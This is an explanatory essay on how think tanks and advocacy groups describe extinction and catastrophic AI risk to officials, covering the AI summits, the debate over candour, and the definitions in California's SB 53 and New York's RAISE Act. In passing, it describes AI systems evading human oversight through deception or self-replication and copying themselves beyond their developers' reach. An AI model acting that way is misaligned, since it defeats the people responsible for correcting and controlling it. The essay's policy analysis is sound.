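# How policy organisations talk to governments about AI risk without doom framing

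## Who briefs governments on AI, and why the language became disputed

Policy organisations are think tanks, advisory firms and advocacy groups that try to inform or influence government decisions. Their briefings on artificial intelligence cover risks ranging from fraud and job loss to the possibility that advanced systems could kill everyone. Some people who write these briefings take that possibility seriously but don't raise it with officials, because they expect an official who hears the word "extinction" to stop listening. Others think the omission misleads officials and leads to the wrong policy. They disagree about what an organisation that takes severe AI risk seriously gains and loses by describing that risk in milder terms.

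### The organisations and what they need

A research think tank, such as the Brookings Institution or the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, publishes analysis under its own name. It needs access, which means an invitation to testify or a chance to comment on a draft bill. Officials can withdraw that access without explanation, so a think tank that overstates a danger in one meeting may not get another.

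An advisory firm working under contract answers a question that an agency has set and paid for. The firm needs commissions, and the client usually decides the scope of the work and much of the vocabulary. Research institutes take on such work too. At RAND, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) assessed global catastrophic risks for the Department of Homeland Security, after Congress passed a law on the subject in 2022. They covered AI alongside asteroid and comet impact, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change and supervolcanoes, and they wrote of "existential risks" in the first line of their summary. A contractor can easily use that term when it appears in the statute the client is working under, but a firm hired to advise on procurement standards, for example, would have to bring up extinction without being asked.

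An advocacy group wants a visible decision, such as a vote for a bill or a public commitment from a minister. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign the closing declaration, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Taking that position would have been harder for a think tank that hoped to keep working with the French government. Many organisations do more than one of these jobs. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, describes the center's work as research, field-building and advocacy.

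People worried about AI safety have mostly sought influence through access to decision-makers. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes an "inside game" played from jobs in government, think tanks and AI companies, with protests and hunger strikes a recent addition. The article credits insiders with real results, including President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the British government's AI testing institute and parts of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. It also shows that these gains were fragile, since Donald Trump rescinded the order and the EU prepared to weaken and delay its act. It is hard to tell from this record whether quiet language works, because insiders achieved much of it while others were loudly warning of extinction.

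### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. An AI system that permanently seized power and left people alive but powerless would be an example. The US Code's definition, as published by GovInfo, is narrower. It covers only an outcome "that would result in human extinction", so it would exclude such a takeover. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as mass casualties, that need not threaten humanity's survival. An example would be a chatbot helping a small group build and release a pathogen that kills a million people.

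Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, perhaps because it has copied itself onto computers that its developer cannot reach. People use the term for events of very different severity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, limits it to cases in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that definition but adds that even a permanent loss of control would not always end in extinction or catastrophe. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect such events from public information, even a chatbot that gets round a guardrail technically counts. A policy practitioner interviewed for the study called the term "poorly defined to date". An official and an adviser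 can therefore agree that loss of control deserves attention while one is thinking of a misbehaving chatbot and the other of the end of human government.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, but a single system that outdid the best specialists in chemistry, persuasion, military planning and programming plausibly would. Loss of control is a separate question, since it could happen with a much weaker system and might in principle be avoided with a superintelligent one.

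A frame is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some causes, harms and remedies over others. Suppose testers find that an AI model can plan an attack on a water utility. An adviser can present the same test results as a national-security threat, a product defect or an early sign that humans are losing control of AI.

Doom framing means presenting AI mainly through extinction or civilisational collapse, often as likely or near. A briefing that opens with the claim that AI will probably kill everyone within ten years and relegates every other harm to a footnote uses doom framing, while a forty-page report with two sober pages on extinction does not. People on both sides of the dispute tend to overlook that an organisation can drop doom framing and still discuss extinction or collapse.

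### How wording steers an official

A civil servant or a legislator's aide may spend ten minutes on a briefing paper, so its title and first paragraph largely determine what happens to it, starting with which office handles it. Congress put the legal definitions of existential and global catastrophic risk in the emergency-management part of the US Code. On GovInfo, they appear in a chapter that otherwise consists of the reform act passed after Hurricane Katrina. Under that scheme, an adviser who calls AI an existential risk is handing it to people who plan for hurricanes and have no say over how a company trains a model.

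*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, is written for security staff. Its subtitle, "Indications & Warning", is the phrase intelligence services use for watching for signs of a coming attack, and the report grades warnings on a scale from 0 to 5. Security staff already have procedures for acting on ambiguous signs, and this vocabulary presents AI as a subject for those procedures.

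Wording also affects how urgent a risk seems. The July 2025 Brookings commentary *Are AI existential risks real* accepts that the existential danger will have to be faced one day, but argues that there is "still plenty of time" because AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research at the level of an ordinary technician. That judgement dated quickly: by February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recorded that AI systems were better at planning and more able to undermine oversight than a year before. But policymakers do tend to dismiss existential concerns as speculative, as the commentary says, and this is a real obstacle. A busy official can treat an "existential" risk as a matter for the distant future, but must deal with a cyberattack on a hospital now. The safety report's summary of loss of control, "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity", is honest but hard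 to use, because officials often rank risks by multiplying probability by damage, and experts do not agree on the probability.

How a risk is described also affects which remedies seem proportionate. The 2023 statement on extinction risk proposes no policy, but the Georgetown academic Mark MacCarthy, in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025), read it as "a clear call to go slow on AI development". An official might easily read it the same way. If human survival is at stake, a pause seems proportionate and a reporting requirement seems feeble, whereas testing before release seems about right if the same systems mainly help criminals and weapon-makers.

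Other critics think extinction talk pushes policy the opposite way. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that it makes documented harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and makes AI companies look like the only people able to manage what they create. His main evidence is a September 2023 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated the words of the extinction statement and seconds later praised the industry's voluntary rules. The sequence is suggestive, but it does not show that concern about extinction led her to favour voluntary rules. The EU later adopted its AI Act, in 2024, with testing and transparency duties that, according to Transformer, safety advocates had championed. MacCarthy and Kayser-Bril therefore agree that the language of extinction changes which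 remedies officials choose, but disagree about whether it makes those remedies too strict or too lenient.

### From the extinction statement to the Paris summit

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called on AI companies to pause their largest experiments and asked whether people should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to become a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, as did Bill Gates, the climate writer Bill McKibben and Ted Lieu, a sitting member of Congress. The Center's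 press release pointed out that Meta's leaders had not signed.

According to the preamble, the text is short because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a sentence with many signatures would show them how many others shared that concern. The announcement on the forum LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, described the aim as bringing the risk "further into the overton window", the range of positions that people can voice in politics without being dismissed as extreme.

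The brief sentence contains no probability or date, no account of how extinction would come about, and no remedy. These omissions made it easy to sign but left officials to work out the policy themselves. The company signatures gave the warning authority, but they also allowed sceptics to cite a commercial motive. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline that same day whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

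In the declaration from the first AI Safety Summit, governments warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm but did not mention extinction. Britain held the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration along with the EU. In a draft that Bloomberg saw and Fortune (2023) reported, "significant, even catastrophic, harm" could arise from AI's "most dangerous capabilities". In the final text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), negotiators strengthened the description of the harm to "serious, even catastrophic" but softened that of the capabilities to "most significant". They also wrote of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where alignment is the match between what a system does and what people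 want from it.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the term was "severe risks". The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 countries and the EU agreed on two capabilities that could pose such risks. One was meaningful help to non-state groups in making or using chemical or biological weapons. The other was the ability to evade human oversight through deception or self-replication. Countries also set out to develop proposals for risk thresholds in time for the following summit, in France. This is probably the period's best case for mild official vocabulary, because ministers agreed to work on the abilities that most worry people who fear extinction, under a heading that governments could use without embarrassment.

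The Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 departed from the pattern of the earlier summits. France named it the AI Action Summit and, according to CSIS, wanted to promote optimism and investment. It had more than 1,000 participants, while the British had capped theirs at 100. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told the audience that "the biggest risk could be missing out", according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). The US Vice President, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He added, in a line The Daily Signal quoted, that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window".

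The closing statement, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada published in full, covers jobs, energy, sustainable development and access to AI. It has one short paragraph on "Trust and Safety" and nothing on catastrophic harm, loss of control or the thresholds from Seoul. MLex, a regulatory news service, compared it with an earlier version, which included a commitment to "clear monitoring" of progress on the voluntary promises from earlier summits. In the final text, the signatories merely "note" those promises.

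Accounts of the change often start with American pressure. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* cites a Times report that the United States wanted no mention of existential risk, environmental impacts or the United Nations, and the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* lists the same three objections. American pressure probably doesn't explain the whole change. The French had their own reasons to prefer opportunity as a theme, and the final text still mentioned both the environment and the United Nations. The United States then declined to sign. Britain also declined, but for nearly the opposite reason. Its spokesperson complained that the text did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security".

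Bengio said the summit had missed an opportunity to take major risks seriously, but MacCarthy was delighted. By his account, officials in 2023 were embarrassed to endorse what sounded like science fiction and afraid to dismiss it, so they adopted "AI safety" as a "malleable" term that could cover ordinary security work and placate the people worried about extinction. He quotes no official who says so, and the Brookings commentary shares whole sentences with his article, so it is hardly independent support. If he is right, mild language won the worried organisations about fifteen months of attention at summits, but was then easy to discard because many officials had never accepted the underlying concern. The race for investment and a new American administration might also have displaced any language, however frank. Side events in Paris still covered AI safety, some of them focusing on loss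 of human control, and within days Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

Official language changed again in July 2026, when *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from Singapore's AI safety institute, gave loss-of-control risk assessment its own heading. The governments in Paris had left it out of their statement seventeen months earlier.

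## Deciding how much of the worst case to state

Suppose the staff of a think tank put the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next twenty years at 10%, and by catastrophe they mostly mean a loss of control that kills a large share of humanity. They have half an hour with an official who is drafting a law that would make developers test their most powerful models before release. They support the law, but they have to decide before the meeting how to handle the 10% estimate. They can leave it out, describe a milder or narrower risk instead, report it as an attributed claim (the stated view of a named authority), or state it as their own view.

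### Four versions of one briefing

Staff who leave the catastrophe out might argue that a testing law would catch faulty products before hospitals and banks depend on them. The official comes away thinking of the law as consumer protection. The meeting isn't awkward, and the staff will probably get another. The problem comes later, if a company offers to publish its own test results in exchange for dropping the law and the official sees no reason to refuse. According to the head of a European think tank, writing in 2026, around ten civil-society organisations made this choice in a joint submission to an international consultation. The submission named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks, although most of the organisations had signed a public call for "red lines" on AI. They hoped it would give them more access to officials, and they worried that officials who disputed one named risk would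 dismiss the rest. His organisation declined to sign, but it had removed the page on risks from its own website to look more institutional, which he now considers an error.

Translation replaces the danger that most worries the staff with one that an official can picture more easily. In this case, they would say that a terrorist might use an untested model to design a pathogen. They believe this, and the official takes the law more seriously than she would a rule about faulty products. But she may write a law that requires tests for biological risks and little else, without asking whether a model can deceive the people testing it. A commenter on Leahy and Alfour's LessWrong post *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023) had talked to people in AI policy while evaluating a grant, and thought that many of them promoted rules for advanced AI by talking about bioweapons. The commenter guessed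 that they sincerely feared bioweapons but feared an AI takeover more.

Staff can raise the risk of extinction without vouching for it themselves by attributing the claim to others. They can point the official to the 2023 extinction statement and to Hinton's and Bengio's signatures on it. She can then check that serious people fear extinction, but she won't know whether her visitors do, or how likely anyone thinks it is. Outspoken campaigners use attribution too. PauseAI's *Communication Strategy* tells volunteers to defer to experts, because people's first reaction to such an extreme scenario is to dismiss it as "crazy talk". The think-tank head recommends that organisations unwilling to name the risk themselves host an event and invite researchers who will.

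Staff who state the risk as their own view would tell the official that they see about a one in ten chance of catastrophe and that this is their main reason for wanting the law. The official then knows what they believe and why they came. She may also decide that they are cranks, which may hurt other supporters of the law. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, is about the strongest version of this approach. PauseAI has a rule against "tactical self-censorship", arguing that if every group copied the cautious ones, nobody would be left to speak the truth. ControlAI, another campaign group, raises extinction directly with legislators and has persuaded some of them to publicly back its statement.

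### The case for restraint

Most of the evidence that frank talk damages credibility is second-hand. Two LessWrong users, habryka and OliviaJ, discussed the problem in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (2023), soon after Leahy and Alfour's post. OliviaJ had worked at Conjecture, Leahy's company, and used to share its impatience with quiet colleagues, but she became more sympathetic to them after moving to Washington. She had heard of at least one person whose congressional office took them less seriously after they raised existential risk, and other staffers told her that the subject would be badly received, though they cited no cases. She didn't give these reports much weight, because she already assumed that most people would find the subject weird. She cared about whether raising it made officials more likely to do good things later.

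She also found the subject slow to explain, because it takes many steps of argument to get from today's chatbots to an AI takeover, and several more to get from there to a testing rule. In the dialogue she admits she is often tempted to mention extinction briefly and move on to something true and closer to the policy, such as foreign adversaries or cyberattacks. That is a reasonable use of a half-hour meeting, and it differs from leaving extinction out because the official has heard the motive and can ask about it.

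A clumsy briefing can also hurt other organisations. The commenter who had talked to policy people described how this might happen. Some newcomers to Washington meet congressional aides, show that they don't know how Congress works, and propose a licensing scheme for AI. The aides are polite and laugh about it afterwards. Six months later, an established think tank brings a similar proposal and finds that people already associate the idea with fools. The commenter thought the effect was real, and said it made established policy staff wary of newcomers. But the damage in this example comes mostly from inexperience, so it isn't good evidence that a competent adviser would do as much harm by including one sentence about extinction.

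Uncertainty about the probability is a better reason for care. Nobody can check a 10% chance of catastrophe against a record of past catastrophes, as an insurer can check the chance of a flood. People who take the danger seriously also disagree about what follows from it. One commenter on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a 2025 essay by Soares, argued from the perspective of someone who puts the risk at 25% rather than 90%. On that view, many ways of stopping AI would make things worse, so the commenter couldn't honestly announce that the whole enterprise should stop. The commenter drew a comparison with Iranian leftists who were sure that the Shah's regime had to end but gave too little thought to what would replace it. This is a good argument against claiming more confidence than one has, but it doesn't justify silence, because an organisation can say "we think it's somewhere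 between 2% and 30%, and we can't prove it". Even PauseAI, which dislikes self-censorship, tells its volunteers to stress uncertainty.

Restraint also makes agreement easier when a measure is worth having for other reasons. For example, tests that might reveal a model escaping human oversight could be run alongside tests for help with weapons or hacking. An official who thinks the risk of extinction is nonsense can still support them, and the staff gain little by making her support depend on a premise she rejects. The think-tank head, who mostly argues for candour, accepts that an adviser needn't be as blunt as possible in a first meeting if a useful recommendation doesn't depend on understanding the catastrophe.

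### The case for candour

Yudkowsky and Soares see four problems with avoiding the subject of extinction. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, written for readers of the book, Soares argues that the practice is dishonest and people notice, that it is probably unnecessary, that it leads to the wrong remedies, and that it takes too long.

Soares's point about dishonesty is partly practical. An adviser's arguments about a danger she considers secondary will tend to sound slightly off, for the same reasons she considers it secondary. His main example is SB 1047, a Californian bill that, by his account, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. A friend of his who had helped write it concluded that it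 had been slightly too controversial, but Soares drew the opposite lesson. Politicians such as Ted Cruz and JD Vance were talking about AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary young industry, and he thought they could hardly do otherwise, because people who expected everyone to die would not ask merely for annual reports.

Soares concedes that the episode fitted both views and so did not settle which was right. A critic replying to the essay asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it had it been stronger, since the companies and investors lobbying against it surely would not have. Soares answered that he remembered expecting a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but to do more for the public conversation, though he allowed that this might be hindsight. The critic seems right about the votes. An organisation that wants a particular bill passed this year may need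 to speak differently from one that wants legislators to understand the danger.

Soares bases his claim that restraint is unnecessary on meetings with officials and reactions to the book. He describes a dinner where the boldest thing any other guest said was that AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The elected official there replied that he was worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, and that this could start within three years. Soares and Yudkowsky also approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one said he had no time, and one, the retired general Jack Shanahan, gave a qualified statement. Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, was sceptical that AI was heading towards human extinction but thought Soares and Yudkowsky's proposals deserved serious consideration. His response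 suggests that someone who disagrees with a candid adviser can still take the advice seriously.

But the endorsers Soares names from that world are mostly former officials, who have less to lose than people still in office. Most elected officials declined to comment on the book, and when the essay was written, no member of Congress who had praised it privately would do so publicly. They evidently saw a risk in saying such things publicly, even if they were glad to hear them. This gives an adviser some encouragement to raise them in a private meeting, but less to do so at a hearing.

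His third objection, about remedies, is the most persuasive. Neither labelling deepfakes nor screening orders for synthetic DNA stops a company from training a superintelligence. Soares accepts that the problems overlap, but doubts that governments will find an adequate response by accident to one they haven't looked at. The think-tank head makes the related point that when officials adopt a recommendation without knowing the reason for it, nobody can defend it once it becomes inconvenient. What happened to the Seoul thresholds in Paris may be an example.

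The argument from time depends on a forecast. Soares cites heads of AI companies who expected AI to outperform human researchers within one to four years, and he doesn't claim to know that they are right. If they are, an organisation doesn't have a decade to move gradually from discussing deepfakes with officials to discussing superintelligence. An organisation that expects slower progress has more reason to build trust first.

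The think-tank head thinks many people in this debate misjudge officials, though he tells readers to discount his view because his organisation makes its living from the kind of work he recommends. In his experience, most of the people who organise summits or staff the United Nations and the European Commission have never had a serious conversation about extinction, and they still worry about the wrong risks. He and his colleagues searched 1,534 submissions to a UN dialogue on AI governance and found that fewer than 1% described the danger in explicitly existential terms, although about 7% raised loss of control more broadly. The count measures what organisations chose to tell the UN, so it is some evidence of what officials hear, but not of how they would respond to a blunter message. Alfour (2026) similarly complains in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that think tanks worry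 about being respectable because they assume officials need persuading, when most officials have never heard the case.

Strategic restraint also depends on political predictions, because an adviser who understates a danger now in order to say more later has to predict how officials will react, how others will react to them, and when it will be time to speak frankly. *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window* argues that such complicated predictions should meet the usual standards of evidence, and that if advisers can't make them reliably, the strategy fails even for someone with no moral objection to it. The same doubt applies to people who expect bluntness to change what politicians can say. In the 2023 dialogue, habryka credited that year's open letters with moving policy after governance specialists had spent years urging people to keep quiet. OliviaJ wasn't convinced that anyone could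 have spoken so loudly before ChatGPT without the backlash the specialists feared. Better AI systems and franker warnings arrived together, so it is hard to say which changed officials' minds.

### When silence misleads

Leahy and Alfour went further than calling silence a mistake. They argued that anyone who hides a belief in a way that predictably leaves others believing something false is lying, whatever the intention. They criticised people who privately thought AI development should stop but publicly supported responsible scaling policies, which are promises by AI companies to add safeguards as their models become more dangerous. They complained that this silence hurt anyone who did speak, because people kept telling them that most of the AI safety community disagreed.

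Some of those people really did disagree. One commenter thought that well-designed scaling policies could bring the risk below 5% if a regulator made them compulsory. Someone who believes that and supports such policies isn't hiding a wish to stop everything. Another reader, replying to Leahy and Alfour on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that a person can want a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaign for $15 because it might pass. That is dishonest only if the person conceals the preference for $20.

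The definition also covers too much. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that people who don't mention their weekly iron supplement leave everyone with a false belief about their diet, and nobody calls them liars. The commenter was drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people in a conversation expect each other to supply what is relevant and no more. An iron supplement isn't relevant to most conversations. But an official who asks an organisation about the risks of AI will reasonably assume that it has mentioned the one it fears most. *On Lies and Liars*, a later post by one of the same authors, expresses disappointment at how many people replied that lies of omission aren't lies, but whether an omission is called a lie matters less than what the listener is entitled to expect.

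On this account, staff who mention the 10% and then spend twenty-five minutes on bioweapons are practising selective emphasis. Never mentioning it is omission, which may or may not be harmless. It becomes deception when they speak or stay silent in order to make the official believe something they think is false, whether about the danger or about their own views. There is much less doubt about whether staff are being deceptive when the official asks a direct question. Another contributor to the LessWrong argument was willing to excuse people for not volunteering their fears, but would call it a lie to answer a question about takeover by implying a lower risk than the speaker privately believed.

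Real answers are harder to classify. At a Senate hearing, Senator Gary Peters mentioned various catastrophic projections and asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. He wanted to know how great a risk it posed and how soon it might matter. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, answered "I don't know". He added that some measures made sense whether AGI was near or far, including independent testing and keeping track of large amounts of computing power. One commenter, habryka, thought the answer didn't fit what he understood of Matheny's beliefs and would give people the wrong idea of what experts think, though he wasn't sure it counted as lying. Another commenter thought that calling "I don't know" a lie was a stretch. Nobody can settle the question without knowing what Matheny believed. A person can honestly not know whether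 the risk is 2% or 20%, but "I don't know, and it could be as high as 20%" would tell a senator far more.

Tone can mislead too, even when every statement is accurate. OliviaJ noticed that people in AI policy often say that the technology has immense potential and immense risks, and that governments must balance innovation and safety. She wouldn't call that a lie, but she thought people who say it don't sound like they believe we might all die. She worried that officials would mention catastrophic risk in press releases without taking a 10% chance of it seriously. She also knew that sounding grave sometimes gets people ridiculed.

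A reader of the dialogue suggested a rule of thumb called the onion test. An adviser may focus on common ground as long as the official wouldn't be surprised to learn the rest of her views. She can be brief about extinction, but she can't give a false impression of herself. The rule also applies to affiliations, and habryka was more troubled by people who hid their ties to the wider movement than by people who found extinction hard to explain.

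### The charge that extinction talk serves the industry

Kayser-Bril, the head of journalism at the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, thinks that talk of extinction protects AI companies, whereas people on both sides of this dispute assume that it would lead to tighter control of them if officials believed it. He compares AI executives to the tobacco executives who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence about smoking by asking for more research. AI executives, he argues, found a different way to avoid regulation, by turning attention to future dangers. He notes that official documents on AI risk from the United States in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not mention societal collapse, and that Elon Musk and other executives backed the pause letter of March 2023 and then carried on.

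The timing is only weak evidence of a motive. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that the executives secretly agreed on a strategy, and thinks it more likely that they noticed the story working and pushed it. Competition is another explanation for their failure to pause. According to Leahy and Alfour, many company leaders say privately that AGI development should stop but won't say so publicly because it would hurt them in the race with their rivals. The argument also doesn't explain why scientists and campaigners with no AI product to protect say the same things.

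His point about attention doesn't depend on motives. If an official with limited staff moves them from discrimination in welfare systems to superintelligence, people whom an algorithm has wrongly refused benefits are worse off. At least one experiment with members of the public found no sign that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from current harms, though officials dividing up a budget might behave differently. PauseAI tries to avoid choosing between current and future harms by telling volunteers to acknowledge deepfakes, job losses and surveillance as harms that more powerful AI will make worse.

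Leahy and Alfour make almost the same accusation against mild language, arguing that moderate talk about responsible scaling gives companies a respectable reason to keep building. Both accusations could be right in particular cases, because whether a warning helps companies depends on the remedy proposed with it. Speakers who praise voluntary promises are useful to the industry whether or not they mention extinction, and those who argue for a compulsory testing law are much less useful to it.

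### Could the official fairly complain?

Suppose the law passes and a journalist then publishes the think tank's internal estimate of 10%. The official reads it and thinks back to the meeting.

If the staff had left catastrophe out, the strength of her complaint would depend on how she used their advice. Suppose she had won the last few votes she needed by giving up the regulator's power to block a release, while keeping the duty to report test results. That would be a small concession for someone worried about faulty products. But the staff considered that power the most important clause in the law, and they let her give it up without telling her why it mattered. She could fairly say that they had misled her. Her complaint would be much weaker against a contractor she had asked only which agency should run the testing laboratories.

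Suppose a policy organisation talks to an official about bioweapons when its main concern is something else. Everything it tells her is true and sincere, but she takes bioweapons for its main concern and designs her tests accordingly. She could fairly complain, and the organisation could have prevented the misunderstanding with a sentence such as "this isn't our biggest worry, and we can tell you what is". It would be worse to mention catastrophe as something that might happen in unlikely but extreme cases. Soares gives that phrasing as an example of evasion when the speaker thinks the danger is substantial. A 10% chance is literally unlikely, but an official who hears about extreme cases all week will probably imagine one in many thousands.

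She has less to complain about if her visitors told her what Hinton and Bengio think. She would then have known that respected scientists feared extinction, and could have asked her visitors whether they agreed. If she did ask, and they replied that their work focused on nearer-term issues, she has every right to be angry. If she didn't ask, her complaint would rest on how they had spoken. Staff who mention what "some scientists" fear as if it were a curiosity sound more sceptical of the idea than they are.

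Staff who had given the 10% as their own view could still have misled her. They might have presented the number as a finding, or failed to mention that other well-informed people put the risk far lower. They might also have used the size of the danger to win support for a law that would barely reduce it. If they think testing would lower the risk from 10% to 9%, she needs to know that. One commenter on Leahy and Alfour's post thought organisations should state both what they would ideally like and what they are pushing for now. In this meeting, the staff could say that they put the chance of catastrophe at around 10%, that many experts disagree, and that they would like much stronger controls than this law provides. They could add that the law is worth passing even if they are wrong about the risk, because the same tests would catch a model that helps people build weapons. This would take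 about a minute, leaving the rest of the half hour to discuss the law.

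## Choosing the terms: existential, catastrophic, security, loss of control

Once an organisation has decided how much of its worry to disclose, it still has to choose a term for the risk. Officials copy terms from briefings into bills, agency titles and budget lines, so the choice can have lasting effects. An adviser could accurately describe the same runaway AI system as an existential risk, a catastrophic risk, a safety failure or a security threat, but with each term a different department would be responsible and a different law would seem the obvious response.

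### Existential risk and superintelligence

"Existential risk" covers only permanent ruin, so it leaves out disasters people could recover from, including a pandemic that killed a hundred million. "Extinction" is plainer, but it also leaves out an AI takeover that people survive. Hardly any official has the job of preventing either. The natural audience for both terms is a head of government or a foreign ministry, because no country can remove the danger by regulating only its own companies. Both terms suggest a halt or a treaty and are little help to someone writing an ordinary rule.

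"Superintelligence" is easier to legislate about than a harm such as extinction, because it names a machine, which parliaments can ban as a product. After the American midterm elections of 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), saw bipartisan support emerging for proposals ranging from mandatory kill switches to bans on superintelligence. The term doesn't cover today's models or most of the crimes that people commit with them.

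The term "superintelligence" also creates a drafting problem, because an inspector can't easily tell whether a system that doesn't exist yet will meet the definition. It may also make a defence ministry want such a system. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, which an official could take as a reason either to ban the technology or to build it first.

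### Catastrophic risk in the statutes

California legislators gave "catastrophic risk" a legal meaning in SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models that they enacted in September 2025. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, it is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. More than a billion dollars of property damage also qualifies. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have done one of the following:

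- given "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evaded "the control of its frontier developer or user".

California's threshold is low by the standards of people who worry about extinction. Its definition covers a model that might kill more than 50 people, whereas a global catastrophic risk under the federal emergency-management statute has to threaten civilisation worldwide. Extinction would also meet California's definition, but a company assessing its model needn't say whether it is considering extinction or a much smaller disaster. Because the harm must come from a single incident, the definition excludes harm that builds up slowly, such as discrimination,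 job loss or a gradual transfer of decisions to machines.

Advisers who use the term "catastrophic risk" can cite SB 53 in support. If a legislator's aide thinks loss of control is science fiction, an adviser can point out that the law's findings list it alongside hacking and biological attacks. The law also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so their lawyers have to take the phrase seriously.

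New York's RAISE Act shows that a law's definition of harm only partly determines what the law requires. Its first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined "critical harm" as "the death or serious injury of one hundred or more people", or at least a billion dollars in damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or a crime that a model commits autonomously. Developers had to test whether a model could evade control, but the definition did not list evasion as a separate cause of critical harm. The legislature then repealed that article and replaced it with a text from the New York State Senate (2026) that repeats California's definition almost word for word. According to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect in January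 2027.

| | California SB 53 | RAISE Act, 2025 text | RAISE Act, 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined term | Catastrophic risk | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Evading control listed as a route to harm | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ban on deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general; homeland security and emergency services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
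| Usual deadline for reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

New York adopted the wording that people worried about loss of control would prefer, but gave up the strongest remedy in the same amendment. The maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. An organisation that had campaigned only for the definition could have counted the amendment as a victory.

Calling a risk "catastrophic" also affects which level of government handles it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, speaking on a panel in Washington, wanted states to keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, follows a similar division. *EPIC Contends No President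 or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) says the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main remedies in the Californian and New York laws. One of the bill's sponsors has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand. An adviser who persuades a state senator that AI is a catastrophic risk may therefore also be supplying the argument for removing it from her authority.

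### From AI safety to AI security

"AI safety" is the broadest of these terms. It can cover accidents, misuse, loss of control, biased decisions and chatbots that upset their users. Science ministries and product regulators are used to the word "safety", which suggests testing and technical standards. The term's breadth helped governments agree at Bletchley Park, but it also meant officials could dislike the whole subject because they disliked one part of it.

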